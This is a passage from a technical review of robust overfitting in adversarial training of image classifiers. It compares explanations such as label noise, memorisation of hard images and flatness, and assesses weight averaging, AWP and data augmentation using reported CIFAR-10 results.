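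Removing hard images reduced robustness only slightly. With PGD training, 40% of the CIFAR-10 images could be removed before the best AutoAttack accuracy fell by a full point. In ordinary training, however, models trained on the low-scoring half of the images had better clean accuracy than those trained on the high-scoring half. So "low quality" here means unhelpful for adversarial training, and deleting these images lowers clean accuracy.

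The same three researchers then connected data quality with wrong labels. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), they derived a lower bound on the share of attacked training images whose copied label is wrong. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here ε is the attack limit, and q is the average true probability of the given label on the unaltered images. L, σ_m and σ_M describe how steeply the true label probabilities change around an image and how curved they are. For small attacks the first term dominates, so the guaranteed amount of label noise grows with the attack limit and with the ambiguity of the images. If an attack moves a tenth of the true probability from "cat" to other classes and all such images keep the label "cat", about a tenth of the labels are wrong. The bound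 therefore explains with one mechanism why small attack limits and high-quality images both avoid overfitting. It assumes an attacker who knows the true label probabilities, and extending it to a real classifier requires further error terms.

An experiment in the same paper separates the effect of wrong labels from that of the adversarial training process. The researchers attacked 5,000 images once, then trained a network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. The network overfitted clearly with an attack limit of 16/255, but did not overfit on the original images. Random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting even at 80/255. Altering pixels therefore causes overfitting only if the changes push images towards other classes.

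This work also complicates the earlier conclusion about double descent. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a Wide ResNet at a constant learning rate for far longer than the usual 200 epochs, and its robust test error fell again after 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only got worse after its best point, and a small one never overfitted. Robust overfitting may therefore be the middle part of a double-descent curve over training time, at least in large networks, even though widening a network does not remove it within a normal training run.

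### Small losses and large losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They noticed that nearly all training images have a small loss under a weak attack, while under a strong attack some have a small loss and others a large one. Since only strong attacks lead to robust overfitting, either the small-loss or the large-loss images could be responsible, so they removed each group in turn from CIFAR-10 training at the 8/255 limit.

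Removing large-loss images at epoch 100, just before robust test accuracy normally begins to decline, still left a clear decline. Removing small-loss images throughout training eliminated it. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and with an ℓ2 limit. The researchers concluded that small-loss images cause robust overfitting, and contrasted this with the view of Dong, Xu and colleagues that hard images cause it.

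Most of the contradiction disappears when we consider when the losses became small, because a loss describes an image at one moment, whereas learning stability summarises a whole run. Yu and colleagues separated the images that already had a small loss before epoch 100 from those that only reached one afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Under the memorisation account, an image that the network suddenly fits after failing to for 100 epochs is a hard image being memorised.

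The way they removed images supports the same conclusion. They dropped an image from a training step whenever its loss was below a threshold. A hard image stopped contributing as soon as the network began to fit it well, so the network could not memorise it. This resembles flooding, the method that worked for language models, but is applied to each image separately.

The results on removing hard images still conflict. Removing 30% of the images by learning stability helped, but removing those with the largest losses at epoch 100 did not. If hard images are the cause, both should have helped. Perhaps the loss at a single epoch is too crude a measure, and enough moderately hard images stayed in for the network to memorise. Testing both kinds of removal on the same network, with equal numbers of images removed, would show whether this is right.

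Yu and colleagues used their result to design a training method called MLCAT (minimum loss constrained adversarial training), which raises the loss of small-loss images instead of discarding them. On CIFAR-10, an image counts as small-loss if its loss is below 1.5. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, so this threshold corresponds to a probability of 22%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, or a loss of 2.3, so the "small-loss" images include many that the network barely recognises.

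MLCAT comes in two versions. The loss-scaling version multiplies each small loss until it equals the threshold, which also makes the image's gradient larger. The other version builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies it to the original weights. AWP chooses the shift to raise the loss on all images, while MLCAT chooses it to raise the loss on the small-loss images only. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

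| Training method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |
| MLCAT with loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling appears to eliminate robust overfitting under PGD-20, with a gap of 0.03 points and a higher peak than plain training, but AutoAttack cuts its accuracy in half. Yu and colleagues had expected such a weakness, because earlier work had shown that scaling the loss leaves a network open to attacks that rescale its outputs. They included this version only to test their explanation.

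The weight-perturbation version of MLCAT has a gap of only 0.38 points under AutoAttack. But plain AWP has an even smaller gap, 0.25 points, without singling out small-loss images. Most of the benefit may therefore come from weight perturbation itself, which favours flat regions of the loss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele found in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) that flatness decreases as robust overfitting sets in. The removal experiments are better evidence for the small-loss explanation than the success of MLCAT.

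### Features shared by several classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* examines which features the network stops using, rather than which training images cause robust overfitting. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels are a cross-class feature. They help the network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise its score for "truck". With one-hot labels, any probability the network assigns to "truck" for an image of a car adds to the loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have.

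The study measures this in the last layer of the network, where each class's score is a weighted sum of features. For each class, it lists how much every feature contributes to the score on attacked test images of that class. It computes the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes and adds up the positive values. A high total means the classes rely on many of the same features. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so the total could reach 90.

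In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the total similarity rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 at the end, an average drop from about 0.28 to 0.10 per pair. Heat maps of selected images show the same change. For one image of a car, the best checkpoint used most of the vehicle, including the wheels, while the last one focused on the roof and misclassified the image under attack. The similarity also fell on CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 limit, and in a vision transformer.

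Larger attack limits give the account a harder test, because robust overfitting gets worse up to 8/255 and then milder again:

| Attack limit in training | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the network keeps most of the features shared across classes, and the best and last checkpoints hardly differ. At very large limits, it never learns as many of these features, so it has fewer to lose. The label-noise bound does not obviously explain why the decline becomes milder again at very large limits, which is some evidence for the cross-class account.

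A theorem in the same study supports part of this. It applies to a linear classifier for three classes, with one feature for each class alone and one shared by each pair of classes. Below some attack limit ε₀, the classifier with the lowest loss uses the shared features. Above ε₀, it gives them a weight of zero, even though using them would make it more accurate under attack. Softer labels raise ε₀, which could explain why they help against overfitting.

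However, the theorem averages the loss over every possible image, so its classifier has no finite training set to memorise. It also compares finished classifiers at different limits rather than following one classifier over time. The measurements on real networks are correlations. Filling a network's last layer with memorised details of single images would also make its classes share fewer features, so the loss of wheels could be a symptom of memorisation rather than a separate cause.

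### Forgotten test images and memorised noise

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how memorisation harms performance on test images. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities that an already robust teacher assigns, instead of from one-hot labels. Lee and Chung set out to explain why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a worse student.

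They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and tested each network at its best epoch on attacked training images. With a ResNet-18, all 60 networks classified 21,899 of the 50,000 images correctly, and all 60 failed on 5,217. They call the images that all 60 networks failed on unlearnable, but which images these are depends on the architecture. There were only 1,559 with a larger Wide ResNet and 8,979 with a small MobileNet.

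Next, they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran plain PGD training. The ResNet-18 learned almost all of the shuffled labels, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell along nearly the same curve as in a normal run. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously damaged robust accuracy. This is the cleanest evidence for memorisation so far, because random labels would have made a difference if the network had been learning anything useful from the unlearnable images.

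They also followed individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. Under PGD-20, and averaged over ten runs of PGD training, these were the shares of the test set:

- 34.36% were correct at both checkpoints.
- 10.21% were correct only at the best checkpoint. Lee and Chung call them the forgotten set.
- 3.30% were correct only at the last checkpoint.
- 52.13% were wrong at both.

Between the best and last checkpoints, the network forgot about 1,020 of the 10,000 test images, meaning it no longer classified them correctly under attack, and it gained 330 others. The net loss of about seven points therefore understates how many images changed. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified over 95% of the forgotten images correctly, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as the attack grew stronger, to nearly zero at 8/255. The way these images were chosen explains the near-zero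 accuracy but not the high accuracy without an attack. The network's margin on these images is too small to withstand an attack but enough to classify most of them correctly without one, which explains why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not decline.

Their theorem describes how memorised noise could have this effect. It rests on a simplified setting:

- There are two classes, and each image consists of patches. One patch carries a signal that reveals the class, and the rest contain random noise.
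- Most training images carry a signal that the network can learn. A few carry a different signal, which the network cannot use because the analysis forces its weights to ignore it.
- The network has two layers, and each patch has at least roughly as many dimensions as the square of the number of training images.
- The attack limit is larger than the typical noise in one dimension but smaller than the signal.
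- During training, the attacker can alter only the signal patch. At test time, the attacker can alter the whole image.

Under these assumptions, the network first learns the useful signal. If every training image carries that signal, the gradients then shrink, the network's response to noise stays tiny, and its robust test error approaches zero. If a few images are unlearnable, they keep producing gradients. The network cannot use their signal, so it memorises the noise patches of at least one of them. An attacker can then outweigh the signal in a new image by adding a small amount of that noise. Robust test error ends up at 50% or more, no better than guessing, even though the network still responds to the useful signal.

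This reproduces the early rise and the late decline. It also fits the theorem on benign overfitting in transformers, where every image carried a learnable signal. One weakness is that the attacker is restricted during training. Real PGD training attacks every pixel, so it provides some training against the kind of noise that the test-time attacker exploits here. The theorem shows that memorised noise can ruin robustness, but it doesn't show how much of an eight-point decline on CIFAR-10 comes from that noise.

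Comparing network sizes also casts doubt on whether the number of unlearnable images determines the size of the decline. The larger Wide ResNet has less than a third as many of these images as the ResNet-18, but Yu and colleagues measured a slightly larger PGD-20 gap for such a network (8.20 points) than for a ResNet-18 (7.86 points). The larger network may memorise its smaller set more thoroughly.

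For distillation, the theorem implies that a teacher should be unsure about images the student cannot learn. Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an unsure one across five distillation methods. The confident teacher's students lost 7.23 points on average between their best and last checkpoints, while the unsure teacher's students lost 0.53. The confident teacher was more robust under AutoAttack (66.10% against 57.71%), but its students averaged 40.68%, compared with 50.59% for the unsure teacher's students. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but across a wider collection of public models, the teacher's uncertainty on images the student cannot learn correlated strongly with the student's robustness.

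### The loss on unaltered images

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and Combating Robust Overfitting via Input Loss Landscape Analysis and Regularization*, attributed robust overfitting to a different part of training, the reduction of the loss on clean images. Plain adversarial training has no separate term for this loss. But the loss on an attacked image equals the loss on the clean image plus the increase caused by the attack, so training can lower the total by lowering the clean part. If this continues, the network might improve on clean images while its margins against attacks shrink. The forgotten images are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with memorised noise. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing only how strongly the network fits clean images.

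ExGrad, a recent training method, comes close to doing that. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, compute three gradients for each batch: one from the clean images, one from the attacked images, and one from the attacked images with AWP's shifted weights. They try a small step along each and measure how much it changes the network's margin on the attacked images, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. They then combine the gradients as

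$$g = \beta_{\text{clean}}\,g_{\text{clean}} + \beta_{\text{adv}}\,g_{\text{adv}} + \beta_{\text{awp}}\,g_{\text{awp}}$$

and choose the coefficients that promise the best margins. The coefficients must sum to one, and a radius R limits their size, but they may be negative. The clean coefficient soon became negative in nearly every batch. In other words, the method found it useful to subtract the clean gradient.

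Ye and colleagues also set the clean coefficient by hand, with R = 1, and let the other two coefficients adapt. As they lowered the clean coefficient from 0.1 to 0, −0.1 and −0.2, PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.53% to 56.44%, 57.12% and 57.40%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 81.17%.

These results provide little evidence about robust overfitting, although they appear to support Li and Spratling. Ye and colleagues measured all these accuracies at the best checkpoint, so they do not show whether subtraction reduces the later decline. AWP had already removed much of that decline before subtraction. The timing also fits poorly, because with R = 0.8 the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, about 100 epochs before the decline usually starts.

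Even with the subtraction, the combined step usually reduced the clean loss, because the gradients from attacked images point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient. Over the last 50 epochs with R = 1, the step's component along the clean gradient averaged 27% of that gradient's length. Some of the gain was also specific to PGD. The full method with R = 1 beat AWP by 2.47 points under PGD-20 but scored slightly lower under AutoAttack, at 50.71% compared with 51.07% for AWP.

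On CIFAR-100, ExGrad with R = 0.8 raised clean accuracy by 3.84 points over AWP, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ExGrad works by fitting clean images less. Ye and colleagues write that their result is "not evidence that clean fitting is globally harmful". A better test of Li and Spratling's claim would be to subtract the clean gradient from epoch 100 onward in a plain PGD run, without AWP, and track robust accuracy until training ends.

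### What each account implies for an average of checkpoints

None of these experiments tested its explanation by averaging checkpoints, so what follows is inference. A simple model helps to make it precise. Suppose late training adds an error with variance σ² to the output of each checkpoint, and the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ. The average of k outputs then has an error with variance

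$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging ten checkpoints leaves 10% of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but 91% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The formula is exact for a prediction ensemble and a rough guide for weight averaging when the checkpoints' weights are close together. How much averaging helps therefore depends on whether late checkpoints have memorised the same things.

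If memorised labels or low-quality images cause robust overfitting, late checkpoints have probably overfitted in the same way. By the end of training, a network fits nearly all attacked training images, so each late checkpoint must have fitted nearly all the hard ones, with the same labels. The hard images are largely the same even for networks trained from different random starts. An average of late checkpoints should then inherit most of the overfitting. An average that includes checkpoints from before the memorisation should do better, because their less confident predictions on those images reduce the average's overconfidence. The findings of Yu and colleagues suggest the same, since the harmful images are those that reach a small loss after epoch 100 and then mostly stay there.

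The noise-memorisation theorem makes cancellation within one run look even less likely. In its setting, the response to a memorised noise patch grows steadily in one direction, so late checkpoints would contain the same memorised noise with the same sign. Averaging their weights would roughly reproduce a checkpoint from the middle of the averaged period. Separate runs might differ more, because the theorem only guarantees that a network memorises at least one unlearnable image, and different runs could memorise different ones.

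If the cross-class account is right, averaging late checkpoints cannot restore a feature, such as wheels, that none of them use any longer. Averaging could help only if different checkpoints had lost different features, such as wheels in some and windows in others. The similarity score cannot rule this out because it sums over all pairs of classes. If falling clean loss is the cause, late checkpoints would also share the damage, since they all come from the same long period of training that lowered clean loss.

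Combining checkpoints could still cancel some of their errors. The 3.30% of test images that only the last checkpoint got right show that checkpoints differ in more than how far they have overfitted. If a combination of the best and last checkpoints kept every image that either one classified correctly, its robust accuracy would be 47.87%, against 44.57% for the best checkpoint alone. Real gains would probably be smaller, because an attacker can target both checkpoints at once. The learning rate should matter too. After its last cut the weights barely move, so neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, while a higher rate keeps them further apart.

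Lee and Chung's shuffled-label experiment offers a direct way to test whether averaging checkpoints removes memorisation. One could train a network with random labels on the unlearnable images, average its late checkpoints, and count how many of the random labels the average still predicts. Nothing in the other images supports those labels, so any that remain must come from memorisation that the checkpoints share.

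## The first trials of weight averaging

Three research groups tried weight averaging in adversarial training in autumn 2020, a few months after Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting. (Two of their papers are dated 2021.) Two of the groups hoped to reduce the overfitting, and the third was testing anything that might raise robust accuracy.

### The ensemble-attack dilemma

*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) starts with a problem in ordinary ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. An attack follows the gradients of a particular network, so anyone who trains such an ensemble adversarially has to decide what to attack.

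If the trainer attacks each member of the ensemble separately, each member learns to resist attacks on itself, but the ensemble gets no training against attacks on the averaged prediction, which a real attacker will target. If the trainer instead attacks the whole ensemble and gives all members the same altered images, the members end up less robust, because these images are weaker against any single member than images made for it. Training on identical images may also give the members the same weaknesses, which would remove the reason for using several networks.

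The first half of this dilemma has experimental support. Grefenstette and colleagues found that two networks trained separately were less robust together than a pair attacked and trained as one model. The second half is mostly argument, since Hwang and colleagues did not measure how similar jointly trained members become. The joint pair was still more robust, despite any diversity it lost.

Weight averaging largely avoids the choice because the members lie close together. Let f(θ) be a network's output with weights θ, and let θ̄ be the average of the weights θ₁ to θₖ. For small differences between the weights,

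$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(\theta_i) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta_i-\bar\theta) = f(\bar\theta)$$

The middle term is zero because differences from an average sum to zero. The network with averaged weights therefore predicts roughly what an ensemble of its members would predict. An attack computed on the current weights is exact for the member with those weights and, because the average is nearby, nearly exact for the ensemble.

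### Continuing training from the average

Hwang and colleagues kept the average even closer to the network under attack by replacing the current weights with the average at the end of each epoch and continuing training from there. Ordinary SWA does this only once, at the end of training. They also averaged the weights after every training step, over a window of four epochs, or 1,564 steps on CIFAR-10. They describe this as an equal-weight average, but once the window is full, their pseudocode computes an EMA with a decay of about 0.9994, so older weights fade instead of dropping out.

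Replacing the weights every epoch means also recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics every epoch. Attacking the whole training set again would take a lot of computation, but Hwang and colleagues found that unaltered images worked about as well. This surprised them, because attacked images should produce different activations in the network.

They started from epoch 100 of a plain run on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, just before overfitting normally sets in, and trained for another 100 epochs at four times the plain run's learning rate. To make the members more varied, they also changed which images each epoch used. In their best version, they tested the averaged model on the attacked training set after each epoch and made every misclassified image three times as likely to appear in the next epoch.

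| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, averaged | PGD-20 accuracy, plain | PGD-20 accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.91% | 83.85% | 52.76% | 58.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.01% | 87.98% | 56.23% | 60.57% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 51.17% | 55.08% | 25.64% | 28.27% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 57.77% | 59.84% | 28.62% | 31.07% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 91.76% | 92.61% | 58.50% | 61.48% |

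Only part of these gains comes from averaging. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 53.01% with plain training, 56.08% with averaging but no resampling, and 58.56% with extra weight on the misclassified images. Random resampling lowered accuracy to 55.67%.

The three-point gain before resampling also includes the effect of the higher learning rate. The higher rate probably did not help by itself, since Rice and colleagues got a worse peak when they cut the rate only to 0.05, close to the 0.04 used here. More likely, it kept the members further apart, and averaging removed the noise it added.

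The benefit of resampling is harder to explain if memorising hard images causes robust overfitting, because showing the network more of them should then make the overfitting worse. Resampling might have done so later in training, but Hwang and colleagues report only the best checkpoint and the mean of the epochs around it. The benefit is more consistent with the finding of Yu and colleagues that images with a small loss cause the overfitting, since resampling gives those images a smaller share of each epoch.

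The peaks were not one-epoch flukes, since on CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18's mean over five epochs was 58.11%, almost equal to its best value. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only from 58.56% to 58.13%, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change to the image brought it to zero, as it should. But more steps do not help an attack whose gradients have vanished, and Hwang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Their experiments also do not measure the best-last gap, because they include no accuracies for the last checkpoint.

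### An average that leaves training alone

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 models at DeepMind to learn which choices in adversarial training matter. They kept an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, updated at every step, and used it only for testing. Training continued from the ordinary weights, so any difference between the ordinary model and the EMA model came from averaging.

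The plain WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 50.80% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points over ten runs. Weight averaging raised this by 1.41 points, slightly more than the 1.11 points gained by switching to TRADES. With 500,000 additional pseudo-labelled images, the plain model reached 58.41% and averaging added 0.73 points.

These gains are smaller than those of Hwang and colleagues, but the evidence for them is better. The test combined AutoAttack's two adaptive versions of PGD with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at specific wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues chose checkpoints on separate validation images, both with and without averaging. Their selection somewhat favoured averaging, because they tried several decay rates and kept the better of two runs for each, while the baseline was a mean of ten runs. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, this could account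 for a few tenths of a point, but not for a gain of 1.41 points.

The shape of the accuracy curve is more relevant to robust overfitting. The ordinary run's accuracy peaked shortly after the second cut in the learning rate and soon fell. The averaged model reached a higher accuracy and held it for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

The plateau is temporary, lasting 25 epochs of a 200-epoch run, and some of it must be delay, because an EMA lags behind the run. For their final models, Gowal and colleagues used a decay of 0.995 for every 1,024 training images. At that rate, the influence of old weights falls to 37% after about 200,000 images, or four epochs. If the plotted run used a similar decay, lag explains a few of the 25 epochs, and the rest are due to averaging slowing the decline itself.

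### Averaging combined with distillation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, set out to remove robust overfitting by combining SWA with distillation from two teachers. Their training loss is a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss, a penalty for differing from an adversarially trained teacher, and a penalty for differing from a teacher trained without attacks (AI-SCHOLAR, *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*).

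Chen and colleagues report that adding SWA and distillation together raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. The experiments covered five image datasets, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbation limits, and training with PGD, TRADES and a one-step attack. Attacks built on other networks gave no sign that the gains came from vanishing gradients, but this check is weaker than AutoAttack.

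These ranges are for SWA and distillation combined, so they cannot show how much SWA contributed. The teacher trained on unaltered images probably accounts for much of the gain in clean accuracy, which is consistently larger than the gain in robust accuracy. Distillation could reduce robust overfitting on its own by softening the labels, much as temporal ensembling did without weight averaging.

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues found both SWA and the teacher trained without attacks essential, and started SWA at the first cut in the learning rate, exactly when the overfitting starts. When Dong and colleagues changed the settings of SWA, combining it with distillation no longer reliably prevented robust overfitting. Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher could prevent it without SWA if they tuned the distillation well. SWA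 may therefore have helped in the original experiments mainly because the distillation was poorly tuned, and it helped only with a suitable starting point and decay.

### A higher peak and a slower decline

The best early measurement of the gap between early-stopped and final robust accuracy under weight averaging alone comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy was 45.4% with early stopping and 37.2% at the end of training. With weight averaging, the figures were 47.0% and 40.0%.

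Averaging raised the peak by 1.6 points and narrowed the gap from 8.2 points to 7.0. At the end of training, the averaged model was still much worse than the plain model stopped early. The narrowing is also uncertain, because Stutz and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so a difference of 1.2 points is 12 images.

The higher peak is well supported, since Gowal and colleagues found nearly the same gain with a different network. Their 25-epoch plateau makes a slower decline plausible. These trials do not show that averaging alone stops the decline, and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) states that averaged models remain prone to robust overfitting.

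### Why flatness might help

The usual explanation for the benefit of averaging is that it finds flatter solutions, meaning weights that can move a little without raising the loss much. The loss on new images has a slightly different minimum from the loss on training images. Suppose that along one direction the training loss is cu²/2, where u is the distance from its minimum and c is the curvature, and that the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by a distance s. The weights that are best for training then have an extra test loss of

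$$\frac{c\,s^2}{2}$$

Averaged weights tend to land near the middle of a low-loss region, where the loss should be flatter. With one-tenth of the curvature, the same shift raises the loss by one-tenth as much.

Stutz and colleagues turned flatness into two numbers. Let R(θ) be the robust loss, which is the average loss on test images after an attack has raised it as far as it can. Then

$$\text{average-case} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[R(\theta+\nu)\big] - R(\theta)$$

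$$\text{worst-case} = \max_{\nu} R(\theta+\nu) - R(\theta)$$

where ν is a small shift of the weights. The average-case measure uses random shifts, and the worst-case measure looks for the most harmful one. Lower values mean a flatter loss. The attack on the images has to run again for every shifted network, because images made for the original weights would understate the loss.

In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing any prediction. A shift ν of fixed size could therefore be small relative to a layer's weights in one version of the network and large in the other. To account for this, Stutz and colleagues limited the shift in each layer to a fraction of the length of that layer's weights. They used half the length for random shifts but only 0.075% for worst-case shifts, which do much more damage at the same size.

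In the plain adversarial training run, average-case and worst-case flatness both got worse as soon as robust overfitting set in at epoch 60 of 150. Across all the trained models, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Stopping early also gave flatter networks than training to the end.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

If a sharp loss causes robust overfitting, training for flatness should prevent it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced AWP for this purpose. It extends the objective of adversarial training with an attack on the weights:

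$$\min_\theta \max_{\nu} R_{\text{train}}(\theta+\nu), \qquad \|\nu_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here R_train is the robust loss on the training images, and γ limits the shift in each layer's weights, typically to between 0.1% and 1% of their norm. The shift has to raise the loss over the whole batch rather than on a single image, and one step per batch is enough to find it. This adds about 8% to the training time.

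The AWP paper reports these robust accuracies for a ResNet-18, at the best and the last checkpoint:

| Dataset | Limit | Plain, best to last | Plain gap | AWP, best to last | AWP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 53.36% to 44.49% | 8.87 | 59.12% to 55.87% | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 52.79% to 44.44% | 8.35 | 55.39% to 54.73% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 27.22% to 20.82% | 6.40 | 30.71% to 30.28% | 0.43 |
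| SVHN | ℓ2 | 66.87% to 65.03% | 1.84 | 72.57% to 67.73% | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 69.15% to 65.93% | 3.22 | 72.69% to 72.08% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 41.33% to 35.27% | 6.06 | 45.60% to 44.66% | 0.94 |

AWP raised the peak in every case and nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a far larger improvement than weight averaging gave. On SVHN under the ℓ2 limit, however, AWP gave a much better model at both checkpoints but a gap more than twice as large. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* and found the same pattern, with a gap of 4.40 points for AWP and 1.46 for plain training. Stutz and colleagues also say that AWP still needs early stopping, and found that it fails to prevent overfitting when the weight shift is too small.

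### Flatness as a cause or a symptom

The success of AWP is the best argument that flatness matters, because AWP is designed to change flatness. But further results from Stutz and colleagues show that it changes other things too. In this table, robust accuracy on training images and flatness are both measured at the end of training.

| Training method | Best | Last | Gap | On training images | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
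|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.4% | 37.2% | 8.2 | 89.3% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 47.0% | 40.0% | 7.0 | 90.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Label smoothing | 46.0% | 38.8% | 7.2 | 92.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| TRADES | 46.6% | 43.3% | 3.3 | 84.2% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 43.1% | 41.4% | 1.7 | 53.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| AWP | 46.4% | 45.7% | 0.7 | 56.9% | 0.35 | 2.68 |

Entropy-SGD, a training algorithm designed to seek flat regions, found the flattest solution in this table but had the lowest peak, so flatness alone does not make a network robust. Label smoothing made the loss about twice as flat as plain training did, by either measure, but still left a gap of 7.2 points.

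A likely reason is that these measures partly reflect confidence. In the plain run, robust test loss rose to around 4, well above the 2.3 expected from random guessing, so the network was very confident in many wrong answers. A confident network has large output scores, so shifting its weights by a fixed fraction tends to change the scores, and hence the loss, by more. Growing confidence late in training could therefore both raise the robust loss and sharpen it, which would produce a strong correlation without one causing the other. Label smoothing limits confidence but does little to correct the wrong answers.

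AWP also makes the network fit its training images less closely. At the end of training, the AWP network correctly classified 56.9% of them under attack, compared with 89.3% for plain training. Its small gap could come from the flatter loss or from memorising less.

Yu and colleagues' experiments support the memorisation explanation. They eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 by choosing the weight shift using only images with a small loss. When they used only images with a large loss, the overfitting remained and robustness got worse. If resistance to weight shifts were enough to prevent overfitting, both versions should have helped. They also found that large shifts lowered the best robust accuracy, presumably because the network used up capacity on resisting them. The AWP paper has a similar result: raising the shift limit from 1% to 2% gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between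 training and test robustness, but lowered both robustness figures.

Flatness therefore looks more like a symptom of how closely a network has fitted its attacked training images than an independent cause, though TRADES is a partial exception, since it fitted most of those images and had a gap of only 3.3 points. The flatness explanation is weaker still for weight averaging. The averaged network was more robust than the plain one at both checkpoints, even though it was slightly less flat in the average case and only slightly flatter in the worst case. If averaging cancels errors that differ between checkpoints, that would explain the higher peak without any change in flatness. It would not remove memorisation that the checkpoints share, and the averaged network still classified 90% of its attacked training images correctly, about the same share as the plain one.

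## Averaging combined with data augmentation

If late checkpoints have all memorised the same things, averaging them cannot remove the overfitting. One way to check this is to average checkpoints that do not overfit and compare the result with an average, made in the same way, of checkpoints that do. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, which comes from DeepMind like the EMA experiments of Gowal and colleagues, makes this comparison. It controls overfitting by varying the augmentation applied to the training images before each attack.

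### Four ways to alter a training image

Most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 pads each image with a four-pixel border and then crops a random piece of the original size, which shifts the picture slightly. The team compared this with Cutout, which blanks out a patch; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image over another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If CutMix pastes a 20-by-20-pixel patch of a truck onto a cat, it covers 400 of the 1,024 pixels, so the new label is 61% cat and 39% truck. Augmentation comes before the attack, because pasting or blanking afterwards would destroy part of the adversarial change.

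Like Rice and colleagues, the DeepMind team gained little from data augmentation in unaveraged networks. Cutout and CutMix reached about the same peak robust accuracy as cropping, while MixUp's peak was clearly lower. The augmentations differed more in how robust accuracy changed after the peak.

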